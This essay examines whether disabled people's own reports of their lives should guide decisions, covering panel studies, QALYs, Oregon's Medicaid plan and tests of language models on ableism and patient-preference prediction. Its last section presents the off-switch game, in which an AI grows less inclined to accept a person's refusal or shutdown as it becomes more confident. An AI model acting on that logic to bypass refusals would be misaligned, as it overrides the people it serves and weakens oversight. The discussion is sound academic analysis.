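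One way to avoid relying on faulty memory or imagination is to survey the same people every year, before and after some of them become disabled. *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?* (Marsh, 2019) cites research of this kind by the psychologist Richard Lucas (2007), who used two nationally representative panels. One included 679 people who acquired a long-term disability, and the other included 272. Lucas followed the 679 for an average of about seven years before the disability began and seven years after. In both panels, life satisfaction fell after people became disabled, and Lucas found little sign that it recovered. Other researchers analyzed one of the same panels with a different statistical model and found considerable adaptation, so the amount of recovery is still in dispute.

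In Poole's (2022) doctoral thesis on working-age people in the United Kingdom, severity was the largest influence on how well-being changed after a disability began. Poole measured severity by the number of areas of life in which a person had substantial difficulties. Among people with severe but short-term disabilities, well-being fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first year.

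These findings are compatible with the survey of emergency staff, because a person's life satisfaction can fall by a point and stay there while the person remains very glad to be alive. But the panel data undermine the idea that everyone adapts to any disability. A benevolent optimizer that accepted this idea would see little reason to prevent or treat injuries.

### What a good rating can mean

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who become disabled learn new skills, adopt new goals, compare themselves with different people and get used to unpleasant experiences. Any of these changes can raise people's ratings of their own lives, but they do not all affect well-being in the same way. Someone who learns to get around a city by wheelchair is better off on almost any theory of well-being. Someone who stops noticing a constant discomfort is better off if well-being consists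 of pleasant experience, but that change alone adds little if well-being consists of things like achievement and friendship. A benevolent AI could not learn which theory to use from more surveys.

Researchers use the term response shift for a change in what people mean by their answers. Suppose a woman rates her life 8 out of 10 both before and after a spinal cord injury. Her life may be as good as it was, or her scale may have changed. If a 10 used to mean a summer of climbing and now means a month without infections, the two eights do not measure the same thing. She may also have decided that climbing mattered less than she thought and her friends mattered more. That would be a change in her values, and it is much less obvious that anyone should correct for it.

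One test is to ask people about their mood during ordinary days instead of asking them to rate their lives overall. Riis, Ubel and colleagues, in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology*, did this with kidney patients on dialysis and with healthy people. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy from moment to moment, though healthy people expected them to be. This makes it harder to dismiss the patients' good ratings as a quirk of the scale, at least for mood. The study does not show whether the patients had lost other things they valued, such as time.

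Some philosophers raise a more radical doubt, that disabled people who say they would not want to be cured may have an adaptive preference, one that a person forms because the alternatives are out of reach. The philosopher Jon Elster introduced this idea using Aesop's fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they must be sour. Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who defends the view that physical disability is not in itself bad for people, replies that this argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. On one common definition, a preference is adaptive only if the thing preferred really is worse, so critics need independent evidence that disability is worse before they can use the idea to dismiss people who say it isn't.

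Barnes's reply works well for preferences about a disability and much less well for preferences about an institution. The poor mothers in Arnstein's example asked for playgrounds because they did not know what else was possible. A man who has lived in a care home since childhood may likewise say that he doesn't mind going to bed at eight. People with similar impairments who live elsewhere go to bed when they like, which is evidence independent of his report. An official could also use his contentment as a reason to change nothing. A paternalist who wants to save money or avoid trouble can therefore use disabled people's good ratings of their lives as easily as bad ones.

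### Goering's presumption of belief and Marsh's doubts

Goering (2008), in *'You Say You're Happy, but…'*, recommends that bioethicists start from a presumption in favor of believing what disabled people say about their lives. She sees a "troubling tendency" in the field to discount it. She proposes taking the claims at face value and then discussing them openly with the people who made them. Barnes goes further, arguing that people who dismiss such claims often commit testimonial injustice, which means giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice. She adds that majorities have a terrible record of judging the lives of minorities, including gay people and women.

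Marsh sympathizes with this but thinks that appeals to lived experience prove less than their defenders suppose. He separates three claims that a disabled person might make. The weakest is that she values being disabled and would not want to lose her disability. A stronger claim is that her disability does not make her worse off, or would not in a just society. The strongest is that physically disabled people in general are no worse off than others, or would be no worse off in a just society.

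Marsh thinks experience strongly supports the modest claim. Anita, a deaf woman in his example, knows far better than a hearing stranger whether she likes being deaf. But if she has never heard anything, she can't know from experience how happy she would have been as a hearing person. Marsh applies the same standard to himself. He believes he is happier as a philosopher in Minnesota than he would have been as a lawyer in Australia, but admits he probably doesn't know this.

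The boldest claim faces what Marsh calls the problem of mixed testimony. Ellen Painter Dollar, a writer with a disorder that makes bones break easily, says she hates her disability but not her life, and points out that bones are not supposed to crack under the weight of a laptop. Even if only 5 or 10 percent of disabled people strongly dislike the physical effects of their conditions, they could lower the group's average. Marsh complains that Barnes barely discusses such cases. He concludes only that the boldest claim may be false, since he thinks nobody has enough data to settle it.

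He also questions Barnes's argument from history. Some hermits do not want human company and do not think they are missing anything. Many people believe they are mistaken, but the hermits could also point out that majorities have misjudged minorities before. Anyone who rejects the hermits' testimony therefore needs some further reason to trust disabled people's.

Marsh argues that if ordinary psychological adaptation makes disabled people wrong about their lives, it probably makes everyone else wrong too, since everyone adapts to disappointment and loss. A skeptic who doubts only disabled people is therefore inconsistent. Marsh also argues that skeptics have a moral reason to be very confident before acting on their doubts, because if they are wrong, they have insulted and hurt a great many people.

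Goering and Marsh disagree less about individual care than about policy. A surgeon deciding whether to offer Anita a cochlear implant mostly needs to know what Anita wants, and Marsh would believe her about that. A health ministry deciding how much to spend on preventing deafness needs the comparative claims, which her experience supports less well. Much of the best testimony describes how someone lives, rather than rating that life or comparing it with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralyzed and needed someone to reposition her every 20 minutes. She ran a psychotherapy practice, owned her home, made art by mouth and took a blender to restaurants so that she could eat lobster with her friends. Readers can learn from these details how such a life works without taking her word for how happy she was.

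### Disabled people's scores in a QALY calculation

Many health services measure health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year with a health condition counts for less, on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (full health). In the United Kingdom and most other countries, the scores come from the public. The psychologist Kahneman (2008) argued in a lecture that this method measures the wrong thing. He thought that when sighted people say how many years of life they would give up to avoid blindness, they are expressing fear.

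Suppose the public scores a condition at 0.6 and people living with it score it at 0.9. A treatment that lets someone live ten more years with the condition is worth ten times the score. A treatment that removes the condition for ten years is worth ten times the difference between the score and 1.

| Benefit | Public's score (0.6) | Score from people with the condition (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more years of life with the condition | 10 × 0.6 = 6 QALYs | 10 × 0.9 = 9 QALYs |
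| Ten years of cure | 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4 QALYs | 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1 QALY |

The two benefits add up to ten QALYs in each column, so any score that raises the value of keeping disabled people alive lowers the value of treating their condition by the same amount. This can change what a health service pays for. A service that spends up to $30,000 per QALY would refuse a $240,000 life-extending treatment if it used the public's score, which puts the treatment at $40,000 per QALY. It would pay if it used disabled people's score, which puts it at about $26,700. But switching to disabled people's score would also make the service stop paying for a $60,000 cure, because the cure would go from $15,000 per QALY to $60,000.

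Using disabled people's own scores would therefore reduce one bias but create a different problem. Some of the first bias would remain, because ten more years of life would count as 10 QALYs for a non-disabled person and 9 for a disabled person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proposals to supplement QALYs with measures that count every additional year of life equally. Ten more years would then count as ten for everyone, but a health service would still need a way to value treatments that improve life without extending it.

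Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) ask which standard of welfare should guide public policy when people adapt. If policymakers count only how people feel, they will undervalue treatments for conditions to which people adapt well. If they instead count what people would choose beforehand, their decisions will reflect the fear that Kahneman described. Neither standard is clearly right for every decision.

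A single rating of their lives from 0 to 1 also doesn't show which treatments people want. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that most people with achondroplasia, a common cause of dwarfism, would probably welcome a cure for the spinal narrowing that often comes with it, but many would decline hormones to make them taller. Many autistic people would welcome a cure for epilepsy but oppose therapy meant to make them behave normally. A planner could learn these preferences by asking about each treatment.

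### Oregon's Medicaid ranking

Oregon tried to use quality-of-life scores to plan a whole health program. In 1989 its legislators decided to extend Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, to everyone below the poverty line. To afford this, the state would cover fewer treatments. A commission ranked about 700 pairs of conditions and treatments, and the state would pay for those above a cutoff. To estimate how much each treatment improved people's lives, the commissioners used a telephone survey in which about 1,000 Oregonians rated symptoms and limitations. They also held public meetings and used their own judgment to move many pairs up or down the list.

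The plan needed federal permission, which the US Department of Health and Human Services refused in August 1992 because officials thought the plan would violate the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. They objected that the telephone survey had quantified stereotypes about disability, and that a ranking based on those numbers would treat disabled people's lives as worth less. They also questioned particular rankings, including the very low one given to life support for the smallest premature infants.

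Oregon then removed the survey's quality-of-life scores. The commissioners relied more on how well a treatment prevented death, its cost and their own judgment. Federal officials approved the revised plan in March 1993 but required the state to stop ranking treatments by whether they left patients free of symptoms. That test would have counted against people whose disabilities remained after a successful treatment. The program began in 1994.

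Oregon's planners meant well, and they had consulted the public more than most governments do. The information explanation is partly right about them, since they had asked mostly the wrong people. But they dropped the scores, rather than asking disabled people for better ones, because federal officials could block the plan under a law that disabled people had campaigned for. This looks more like the Illinois jury law than like the data that undermined Lorber's criteria, though the officials held the veto, not disabled Oregonians. The change also had drawbacks. Poor people without insurance, some of them disabled, waited longer for coverage, and a ranking that favors preventing death may undervalue things like pain relief and better wheelchairs, which many disabled people want.

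### People missing from the surveys

The people over whom others have the most power are often the hardest to survey. Goering says that her argument concerns people who can express their views, and that people with very profound impairments may be unable to offer any "voice" about their quality of life. Large panel surveys usually begin with private households, so they reach few people in institutions. Residents who do answer may worry about what the staff will think, just as the children at Roehampton hid from their therapist how they ate. Some people may also lack shared words for what has happened to them, which philosophers call hermeneutical injustice. An AI that learned to imitate disabled people's published reports would have all these gaps too.

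People who do not speak may still have things to report. People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralyzed, and many communicate by moving their eyes. Researchers have surveyed them, though the process is slow. Other people who do not speak use letter boards or speech devices, so their absence from a survey may only mean that nobody gave them enough time to answer.

Surveys are harder to use with people who have profound intellectual disabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* (2016) cites research suggesting that people with significant cognitive impairments can choose among alternatives if someone presents the choices in a form they understand. Family members and caregivers can also learn to read how a person expresses preferences, and can often recognize joy, pain and frustration. It is much harder to tell whether the person would accept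 a painful operation to live longer, or whether the idea means anything to them. A caregiver's reading is also another person's estimate, and the caregiver may be tired or have a stake in the answer.

Someone who could never rate their life on a scale may still be able to refuse, by pushing away a spoon, pulling off a breathing mask or screaming whenever a certain attendant comes in. A decision-maker who waits for testimony will learn nothing from this person, but a requirement to stop when the person resists can prevent some mistakes. Stopping will sometimes be wrong, because people also push away food and medicine they need. But for people with the least speech, refusal may be easier to recognize than an opinion.

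### From an average to one person

A good average can hide large differences in how well people's lives go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two hypothetical life-saving operations. One moderately limits how far every patient can move their limbs and has no other effects. The other leaves 98 percent of patients as well off as before or slightly better, but leaves 2 percent totally paralyzed and in severe chronic pain. The average harm might be about the same, yet a cautious patient and one willing to gamble could reasonably choose different operations. An AI that knew the average perfectly would still have to ask how much risk its patient was willing to take.

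How happy people are does not settle what they want, either. Marsh cites a survey of people with locked-in syndrome in which 58 percent did not want resuscitation if their hearts stopped. He reads this as a sign that those people were not flourishing. But the survey's researchers described a "happy majority", so some people who called themselves happy apparently did not want to be revived. A doctor who assumed that a happy patient would want resuscitation could easily be wrong. *Disability, Quality of Life, and Vitalism in End-of-Life Care* notes that a treatment can work physically and still leave a patient unable to do the things that gave her life meaning, and that clinicians are not always good at finding out what those things are.

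The figure of 92 percent is not a reliable guide to whether to overrule someone with a new spinal cord injury who refuses a ventilator, because people who refuse are not a random sample. Imagine 100 newly injured people, of whom 92 would eventually be glad to be alive and 8 would not. Suppose all 8 refuse treatment, and so do 12 of the others, out of fear. Only 12 of the 20 who refuse, or 60 percent, would eventually be glad. These numbers are invented, and the real proportion could be higher or lower. The survey of survivors cannot measure it, because most people whose refusal doctors accepted have died.

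Better information can change a refusal without anyone overriding it. Georgia courts gave Larry McAfee, a man with quadriplegia, permission to die. Gerhart and Corbet report that other long-term survivors then sent him ideas and people in the community offered support, and he chose to live. Kenneth Bergstedt of Nevada had lived on a ventilator for more than 20 years in his parents' care. After his mother had died, and with his father close to death, he asked a court to let someone disconnect it. The judges wanted to be sure he knew about other sources of care, but he died before they ruled. Though Bergstedt already knew what it was like to be paralyzed, he had no assurance that someone would look after him, and a survey of other people's happiness could not have provided that assurance.

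Some clinicians go further and doubt that anyone can give informed consent just after a severe spinal cord injury, before they understand what rehabilitation might do for them. If that is right, a refusal in the first days may not express a settled wish, and there is a case for treating first and asking again later. The danger is that the people who want to continue treatment would also decide when the patient has learned enough to refuse it. Gerhart and Corbet want newly injured people and their families to talk to long-term survivors before deciding, but insist that newly injured people must keep the option to refuse, because some would still refuse however much experience they had.

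## Tests of AI systems: do they learn what disabled people think and choose?

Language models learn to write by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, including a great deal of disabled people's testimony, so studying them is one way to test the information explanation. Researchers have tested whether these models can recognize ableism, write as a disabled person would, and predict what a particular patient would choose. Developers have released stronger models since all of these tests, so poor scores may not apply to current systems.

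### Recognizing ableist comments

In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) collected 200 social media comments, 175 of them ableist. The 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled participants each rated up to ten comments for toxicity and ableism on a ten-point scale, and four language models rated all 200. A comment was toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion.

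| Average rating by | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini and Claude rated the ableist comments significantly less toxic than disabled people did, and about as toxic as non-disabled people did. Llama's ratings did not differ significantly from those of disabled people. The models had the most trouble with comments that sound kind. For example, one comment told an autistic person to consider autism a gift because it makes people smart. Disabled raters gave it 9.67 for toxicity, and GPT-4 Turbo gave it 3.80.

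The models were better at telling ableist comments from harmless ones, but Claude and Llama also rated some comments as ableist when disabled people did not. One comment explained that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur that still hurts them. Claude rated the comment 6.6 for ableism and Llama rated it 6.0, while disabled raters gave it 1.33. A website that used these scores to moderate comments might delete a disabled person's objection to a slur and leave up the remark about autism.

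Another 40 disabled people judged the models' explanations, which many found generic, clinical and judgmental. One comment claimed that blind people can't have light-sensitive migraines. Claude's explanation was that the comment misunderstood disability in general. A disabled participant explained that the comment was wrong because many blind people have some sight.

*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), a newer study, is more favorable to AI. In it, 110 disabled people read short stories about characters with disabilities like their own, marked ableist phrases, explained the problem and rewrote the sentences. The researchers merged the participants' notes into one community version per story, and GPT-4o did the same task alone. More than 100 other disabled people then compared the two versions, believing that AI had written both.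 They agreed equally often with each, about 72 percent of the time. Overall, 43.9 percent preferred GPT-4o's version and 23.4 percent preferred the community's.

Some of this apparent rapid progress may come from the second task being easier. Phutane and colleagues compared ratings that people and models had made separately, while participants in the newer study judged answers they were shown. Some had seen nothing wrong with a story until they read the notes, so their agreement partly measures how persuasive the notes were. GPT-4o also wrote the stories and the first drafts of the merged community version, which the researchers then edited line by line. Participants liked GPT-4o's version for its clarity and consistency, and complained that the community's was wordy and sometimes contradicted itself. A merged text is likely to have those faults even if each contributor wrote well.

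The first group often disagreed about which sentences were ableist. Their agreement ranged from 0.18 to 0.40, depending on the story, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one story, a blind woman feels "a sense of accomplishment" as her coffee brews. A third of the participants who judged that story's annotations thought the line was ableist, so disabled people have no single view of it for a model to match.

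*Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models (Gemma-2 9B, Mistral 7B, Llama-3 8B and DeepSeek 7B) on sentences about autism. The models' judgments matched those of raters who were biased against autistic people more closely than those of autistic or accepting raters. The models tended to flag the word "aspie" even when autistic people used it about themselves, but did not flag sentences that called autism a deficit or an illness.

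Rizvi and colleagues then added 58 examples to the prompt in which people had marked such sentences as ableist. The models still failed to flag sentences of this kind. This counts against the information explanation, because the models had the relevant testimony and did not use it. But these models were very small even by 2025 standards, and larger ones generally learn much more from examples.

### Posing as disabled people

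Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B write social media posts as if they were disabled. In a typical prompt, they asked the model to imagine being a person with blindness, introduce itself and share the day's activities. Each model wrote 360 posts, which the researchers compared with about 1,250 posts by disabled people on six Reddit forums.

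More than 96 percent of each model's posts were positive in tone, while 53 percent of the Reddit posts were negative. Software found signs of moderate or severe depression in 47 percent of the Reddit posts but in none of GPT-4o-mini's, even when it wrote as someone with depression. The words that most distinguished the models' posts included "community", "journey" and "inclusion", while those that most distinguished the Reddit posts included "job", "pain" and "doctor".

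The Reddit posts are not a fair sample of disabled lives either. People often turn to a forum because something has gone wrong, and one of the six forums was for depression. Most of the people with spinal cord injuries whom Gerhart and colleagues surveyed rated their lives well, so a model that imitated Reddit perfectly would describe their lives too negatively. Bombieri and colleagues also had no posts by non-disabled Reddit users for comparison, and those might be nearly as negative.

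The models were also almost always positive when they posed as an ordinary person, so the cheerfulness is not specific to disability. But they wrote more about strength, advocacy and acceptance when posing as disabled people, and more about careers, festivals and dinner when posing as ordinary people. An official who relied on these posts would learn that disabled people want inclusion, but very little about whether they can pay the rent.

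Giving a model real accounts helps it get the facts right. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, studied Persona-L, a system that lets designers chat with fictional people who have Down syndrome. Its language model draws on published material about real people's experiences. Ten family caregivers and professionals tried it and found much of the content accurate, including an enthusiasm for Taylor Swift. But they thought the personas were too polished and far too pleasant. One participant said her stepbrother likes to help with cooking and would never say so, but he jumps up when someone invites him into the kitchen.

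Wu and colleagues had added a stereotype detector that used three smaller language models and did almost perfectly on test sentences about Down syndrome. The test was probably too easy, because GPT-4 had generated most of the stereotyped examples from just 30 human-written sentences. Participants found subtle stereotypes that the detector missed.

No one with Down syndrome took part, so the study measures how well the personas matched what caregivers expected. Those expectations may be too low. One participant thought only "very high functioning" people could do jobs such as waiting tables or customer service. If developers adjusted Persona-L until caregivers were satisfied, the personas might sound more realistic but end up less ambitious than some real people with Down syndrome.

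Models portray disabled people's lives as worse when they fill in a survey than when they write a post. Bombieri and Rospocher (2025), in *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling*, asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 to complete a questionnaire as a US resident, 200 times each. When the prompt gave no other details, no model ever reported a disability, and average life satisfaction ranged from 7.4 to 8.06, compared with 5.96 in a real survey. Telling the models to be "a person with a disability" changed their answers more than specifying a sex or an ethnicity did. Bombieri and Rospocher report that the disabled personas had less education, lower incomes and lower life satisfaction.

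Disabled people do rate their well-being somewhat lower in most studies, so lower satisfaction in the models' answers is not necessarily an error. The models would be wrong if they exaggerated the difference or gave almost every disabled person the same rating. Sameness may be a problem, because across its 200 attempts at simulating an ordinary resident, GPT-4o-mini produced only 10 different questionnaires, and Gemma 3 only seven.

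The stereotypes also depend on the task. *Who's Asking?* (2025) tested what models infer about people who ask disability-related questions. The models mostly predicted that the askers were well off and well educated, though some models predicted low income more often for certain conditions.

### How training can distort testimony

The cheerful posts and the gloomy questionnaires could both come from the way developers train language models. A model first learns to predict text from books and the web, where relatives, doctors, charities and journalists wrote much of the material about disabled people. Chiappone, Marocco and Milano (2026), in *Large Language Models as simulative agents for neurodivergent adult psychometric profiles*, cite research by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson showing that a model asked to speak for a social group tends to describe it as outsiders do and to understate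 the differences within it.

In the second stage, developers train the model to give answers that people rate highly and to avoid offensive ones. Bombieri and colleagues suspect that this training makes the posts cheerful, since a bleak account of disability can look like an insult. They attribute the remaining negative associations to the first stage. They did not test either idea. Mixtral's developer released versions of the model from before and after the second stage, so researchers could test both ideas by giving each version the same prompts.

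The format probably affects which distortion appears. A social media post suits the friendly tone that the model was rewarded for in the second stage. A question about income requires a number, which the model has to derive from whatever it learned about disabled people in the first stage.

Training can also remove minority views without any prejudice. Suppose nine out of ten blind people who write about cooking enjoy it and one in ten dreads it. A model that imitated them accurately would write roughly ten anxious posts in every hundred. A model that always wrote the most likely post would write none, yet it would be right about nine in ten of them. That might not matter to a company designing a cookbook, but a care service that used the model to decide who gets help with meals would fail the people who dread cooking.

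### Predicting one patient's choice

When a patient is unconscious or too ill to answer, doctors usually ask relatives what treatment the patient would have wanted. In a 2006 review of 16 studies, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that relatives and other surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment wishes about 68 percent of the time. In these studies, researchers asked patients who could still speak what treatment they would want in hypothetical illnesses, then compared their answers with the surrogates' guesses. Surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand did no better.

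A machine might improve on this. In 2024 the philosopher Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized patient preference predictor, a language model that developers would train further on a patient's own writing and past decisions. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) describes other possible sources, including medical records, data from wearable devices and recorded conversations. Such a system would have plenty to learn from if the patient had sent thousands of emails, but a man with an intellectual disability who has lived in institutions may have left almost no writing, so the system would have to rely on what staff wrote about him.

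Medical records also show what happened to patients, which may not be what they wanted. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates* reports that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which tell staff not to restart the patient's heart. It attributes the difference to both mistrust of medicine and cultural preferences. A model trained on these orders could learn the pattern without learning which reason applied to which patient. For disabled patients, the records may instead overstate how often they want such orders. If doctors urged them to accept the orders because they expected the patients to have a low quality of life, the model's predictions would reflect the doctors' expectations rather than the patients' wishes.

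Two recent studies tested parts of this task with language models. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), an AI agent predicted whether people would choose CPR in an imagined scenario, based on what they had said about their goals and how much pain or expense they would accept for a longer life. It gave its reasons and used their feedback in the next round. The method therefore includes the person's corrections, at least while they can still give them.

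*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on medical cases. Some versions of a case included a statement from the patient, for example that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The models recommended a treatment, scored how aggressive it was from 1 to 5, and reported whether the patient's values had influenced the recommendation. The test can therefore detect a model that reports being influenced but recommends the same treatment as it did without the statement. Arnstein found officials doing much the same when they consulted poor residents.

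A single accuracy figure can hide errors about the patients who would refuse treatment. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients would want CPR and 20 would not. A program that always answers yes would be right 80 percent of the time, more often than the relatives, but wrong about all 20 patients who would refuse. Researchers should report accuracy separately for people who would accept a treatment and people who would decline it.

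### Simulations built from interviews

Long interviews give a model much more information about someone than a label such as "a person with a disability". Park and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate 1,052 people, each of whom had given a two-hour interview. On a survey of social attitudes, the simulations matched people's answers 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. The share of simulated answers that were right was lower than 85 percent, because people don't repeat all their own answers. If a woman repeats 80 percent of hers, a simulation that does 85 percent as well gets about 68 percent of them right.

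Chiappone and colleagues tried a shorter interview with 26 Italian adults, some of whom had many traits of autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The participants typed answers to 29 open questions and completed four standard questionnaires about such traits. GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B then read each interview and answered the questionnaires as that person. GPT-4o's answers matched the participant's exactly 40 to 66 percent of the time, depending on the questionnaire, compared with 17 to 50 percent for random answers. GPT-4o matched most often on the questionnaire where random answers also matched most often, and it did slightly worse than random on questions about attention to detail.

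On some scales, the simulations were much less accurate for people with stronger traits. On hyperactivity questions with four possible answers, GPT-4o was off by an average of 0.90 points for the 11 highest-scoring participants and 0.29 points for the other 15. Part of the reason may be that people with few symptoms answer "never" to most questions, which is easy to predict. Still, a system like this would be less reliable for the people who most need others to understand how they differ from the average.

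More personal information does not always help, either. *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 could answer questions about hospital discharge instructions as different kinds of people would. When the prompt stated the person's level of education, GPT-4 matched real people on 72 to 88 percent of the factual questions. When the prompt instead stated how often the person saw a doctor or visited an emergency room, GPT-4 matched them less than half the time. The study tested comprehension, not treatment wishes, but irrelevant details could mislead a preference predictor in the same way.

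These studies compare simulations with people's answers on questionnaires or about imagined situations, which can be poor guides to what those people will want later. A perfect simulation of one of the emergency nurses who underestimated the quality of life with a spinal cord injury would repeat her mistaken forecast. If she were then injured and unconscious, relying on the simulation might mean refusing treatment that she would later have been glad to receive. A simulation that corrected her forecast might lead to better decisions for her, but it would no longer predict what she would say.

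### What would an AI trained only on old text recommend?

Researchers can now build language models whose training text stops at a chosen year, which makes a historical test possible. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on about 54 billion words and word fragments of English from 1700 to 1913. They also describe a model of London text from 1800 to 1875 and a larger English model, Talkie-1930. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents similar models for Polish and lists another family, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. All of these cutoffs fall well before UPIAS wrote its constitution in 1974.

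Luo and colleagues tested the models' general ability and their knowledge of events after their cutoffs. There may be no published test of what such a model recommends for disabled people, but one would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could describe a deaf child starting school, a girl with an intellectual disability whose parents are struggling, or a man who hears voices and wants to leave an asylum. They would ask what should happen to each person and vary what else the model receives.

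| The model receives | What the answer could show |
|---|---|
| The facts of the case | Whether the model repeats the expert opinion of its time |
| The facts and testimony that disabled people published before the cutoff | Whether testimony is enough to change the recommendation |
| The facts and the person's refusal, with no reasons | Whether a refusal carries weight by itself |
| The facts, the testimony and the refusal | Whether the model still overrides someone whose reasons it can explain correctly |

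If testimony alone changed the model's recommendation from the asylum to release, that would favor the information explanation. It would favor the structural explanation instead if the model summarized the man's reasons accurately and still recommended keeping him in the asylum, much as Perceval's medical reviewer did in 1841.

Modern knowledge could spoil the test. Talkie-1930 correctly identified the US president of 1936, so later text had leaked into its training. Modern attitudes could also enter when developers use a current model to teach an old one to answer questions. To limit this, Luo and colleagues restricted TypewriterLM's training answers almost entirely to words in old documents, though Claude Opus wrote some of the questions. Asking a current model to pretend that the year is 1880 would be cheaper, but *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, cites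 an argument by Underwood and colleagues that prompting does not remove anachronism.

The old models are also weak. TypewriterLM correctly answered 27.9 percent of a set of hard science questions, and guessing would get about 25 percent. Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, got 51.6 percent. A terrible recommendation from TypewriterLM might reflect bad reasoning more than old prejudice. To tell the two apart, researchers would need control questions on subjects where the advice of 1913 was good.

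TypewriterLM's training text has the same gaps as the historical record. Nearly 98 percent of it comes from digitized books in Harvard Library's collections. These may include a few memoirs by asylum patients, but most people in institutions never published anything. The books may also include some dissent, such as Howe's 1866 warning about institutions. It would be worth testing whether a model's answers ever match Howe's view or always match the majority's.

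Counting how often a model trained only on old text gives better advice than the leading experts of that time would be more useful than checking whether a model trained on text up to 1913 recommends institutions. That recommendation would be unsurprising and, on its own, weak evidence about current AI. Current models also learn from the text of one period, which may contain mistakes about disabled people that hardly anyone has noticed yet. If models trained on text up to 1875, 1913 and 1946 almost never gave better advice than the experts of their time, there would be less reason to expect a current model to give better advice than today's experts.

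### Errors that better models could and could not fix

Better models could probably avoid many of the problems these tests found. Gemini Flash greatly underrated toxicity in 2025 while Llama 3.1 came close to disabled people's ratings, so the error is not built into language models. Developers could reward honest accounts of pain and money trouble as well as uplifting ones. Larger models should be better at noticing who is using the word "aspie" and why.

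Missing testimony is harder to fix because somebody has to collect it. If no one ever gave a woman in a care home a letter board, a more capable model cannot recover what she would have spelled out on it. Researchers would have to spend time with people like her, and do so again as those people's lives and wishes changed.

Other errors would remain even with perfect records. Bombieri and colleagues point out that one disabled person may enjoy being called resilient while another finds it disrespectful, so a model that knows only about the group will offend one of them. Some people also have no settled preference for a model to predict. A man who has never thought about a feeding tube may form a view only when a doctor explains the choice, and that view may depend on the explanation.

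Predictions of what patients want are also hardest to check when patients can't speak for themselves, which is when people need those predictions most. If a system were right about 95 percent of 1,000 unconscious patients, it would be wrong about 50, and nobody could tell which 50. Patients who can speak could correct a wrong prediction, but a doctor could ask them what they want instead of relying on one.

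Someone like María has already refused the monitoring robot, so accurately predicting her choice would only confirm her refusal. A system designed to do what is best for her would still have to decide whether to accept it.

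## A formal model: why a better-informed AI has less reason to accept a refusal

When María turns down the monitoring robot, a well-meaning AI has to decide whether to accept her answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small mathematical model of when an AI would let a person switch it off, and the same mathematics covers any refusal. In the model, an AI that wants to help has a good reason to let people decide, but that reason usually gets weaker as the AI becomes surer of what is good for them.

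### How the off-switch game works

An AI is considering one action, such as installing the monitor. It can act at once and bypass any objection, do nothing, or propose the action and let the person decide. The AI cares only about the person's good, but it doesn't know the action's exact value to her, *u*. This value is positive if the action would help her and negative if it would harm her. Doing nothing is worth 0.

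Suppose that María never errs, so she agrees whenever *u* is positive and refuses whenever it is negative. The AI then loses nothing by letting her decide. If she agrees, the action goes ahead anyway, and if she refuses, she has prevented a mistake. Deference is worth

E[max(*u*, 0)] − max(E[*u*], 0)

where E means the average over everything the AI thinks possible. The first term is what the AI expects if María always picks the better outcome. The second is what it expects if it has to choose by its own average estimate. The difference is never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out either way.

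*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If the assistant thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 on average and asking her first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the assistant still has a reason to ask, but a very small one.

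The game describes incentives that real systems may not follow. Neth acknowledges that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to calculating expected values. The game is still a useful test of the structural explanation because its agent has no prejudice or selfishness and acts only on its estimate of someone's good.

### How many mistakes a confident AI will tolerate

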